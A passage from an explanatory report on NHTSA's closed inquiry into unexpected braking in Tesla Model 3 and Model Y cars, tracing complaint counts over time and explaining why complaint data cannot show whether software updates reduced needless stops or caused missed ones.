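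### The closed inquiry into Tesla's needless braking

An earlier NHTSA inquiry concerned the opposite error and ended without a recall. Tesla drivers complained that, with driver assistance on, their cars braked suddenly at higher speeds when nothing ahead required it. The agency opened the case on 16 February 2022 after receiving 354 complaints. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) estimates that the case covered 416,000 cars, all Model 3 and Model Y from model years 2021 and 2022, and lists no crashes or injuries at that point.

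By 4 May 2022, the number of complaints had risen to 758, as NHTSA (2022) told Tesla in a letter. When the agency closed the case on 29 June 2026, which it announced in early July, NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) listed 1,182 reports. The pace had therefore changed greatly:

| Period | New complaints | Per week |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February to 4 May 2022 | 404 | about 37 |
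| 4 May 2022 to 29 June 2026 | 424 | about 2 |

Tesla updated its software during the inquiry, and complaints may have fallen because the cars made fewer needless stops. But news of the investigation probably prompted owners to report events from earlier months, which would have inflated the first figure. Few owners complain twice about the same problem, and some may have got used to it or stopped using the system. The complaints also don't show how many miles the cars drove with driver assistance on, so they can't be used to compare the rate of needless braking before and after an update.

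In its closing document, NHTSA cites "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers" and adds that closing the case is not a finding that no defect exists. The decision thus concerns the danger observed over four years and doesn't certify the repair. A judgement on how Waymo's cars handle school buses would be harder to reach, because a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone leaves little evidence of how close it came, whereas hundreds of drivers had experienced the braking and reported what followed.

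The complaints also give no information about a possible side effect of reducing needless braking. If a developer does this by requiring more evidence before the system brakes, the car may brake too late for a real obstacle. Drivers who brake in time themselves may not notice that the car would have failed, so they wouldn't report it. NHTSA is now asking Tesla about this trade-off in its separate investigation of how the cars detect poor visibility. To measure it for the braking updates, Tesla would have to run the old and new software on the same recordings and count how many needless stops and how many necessary stops the new software no longer makes.
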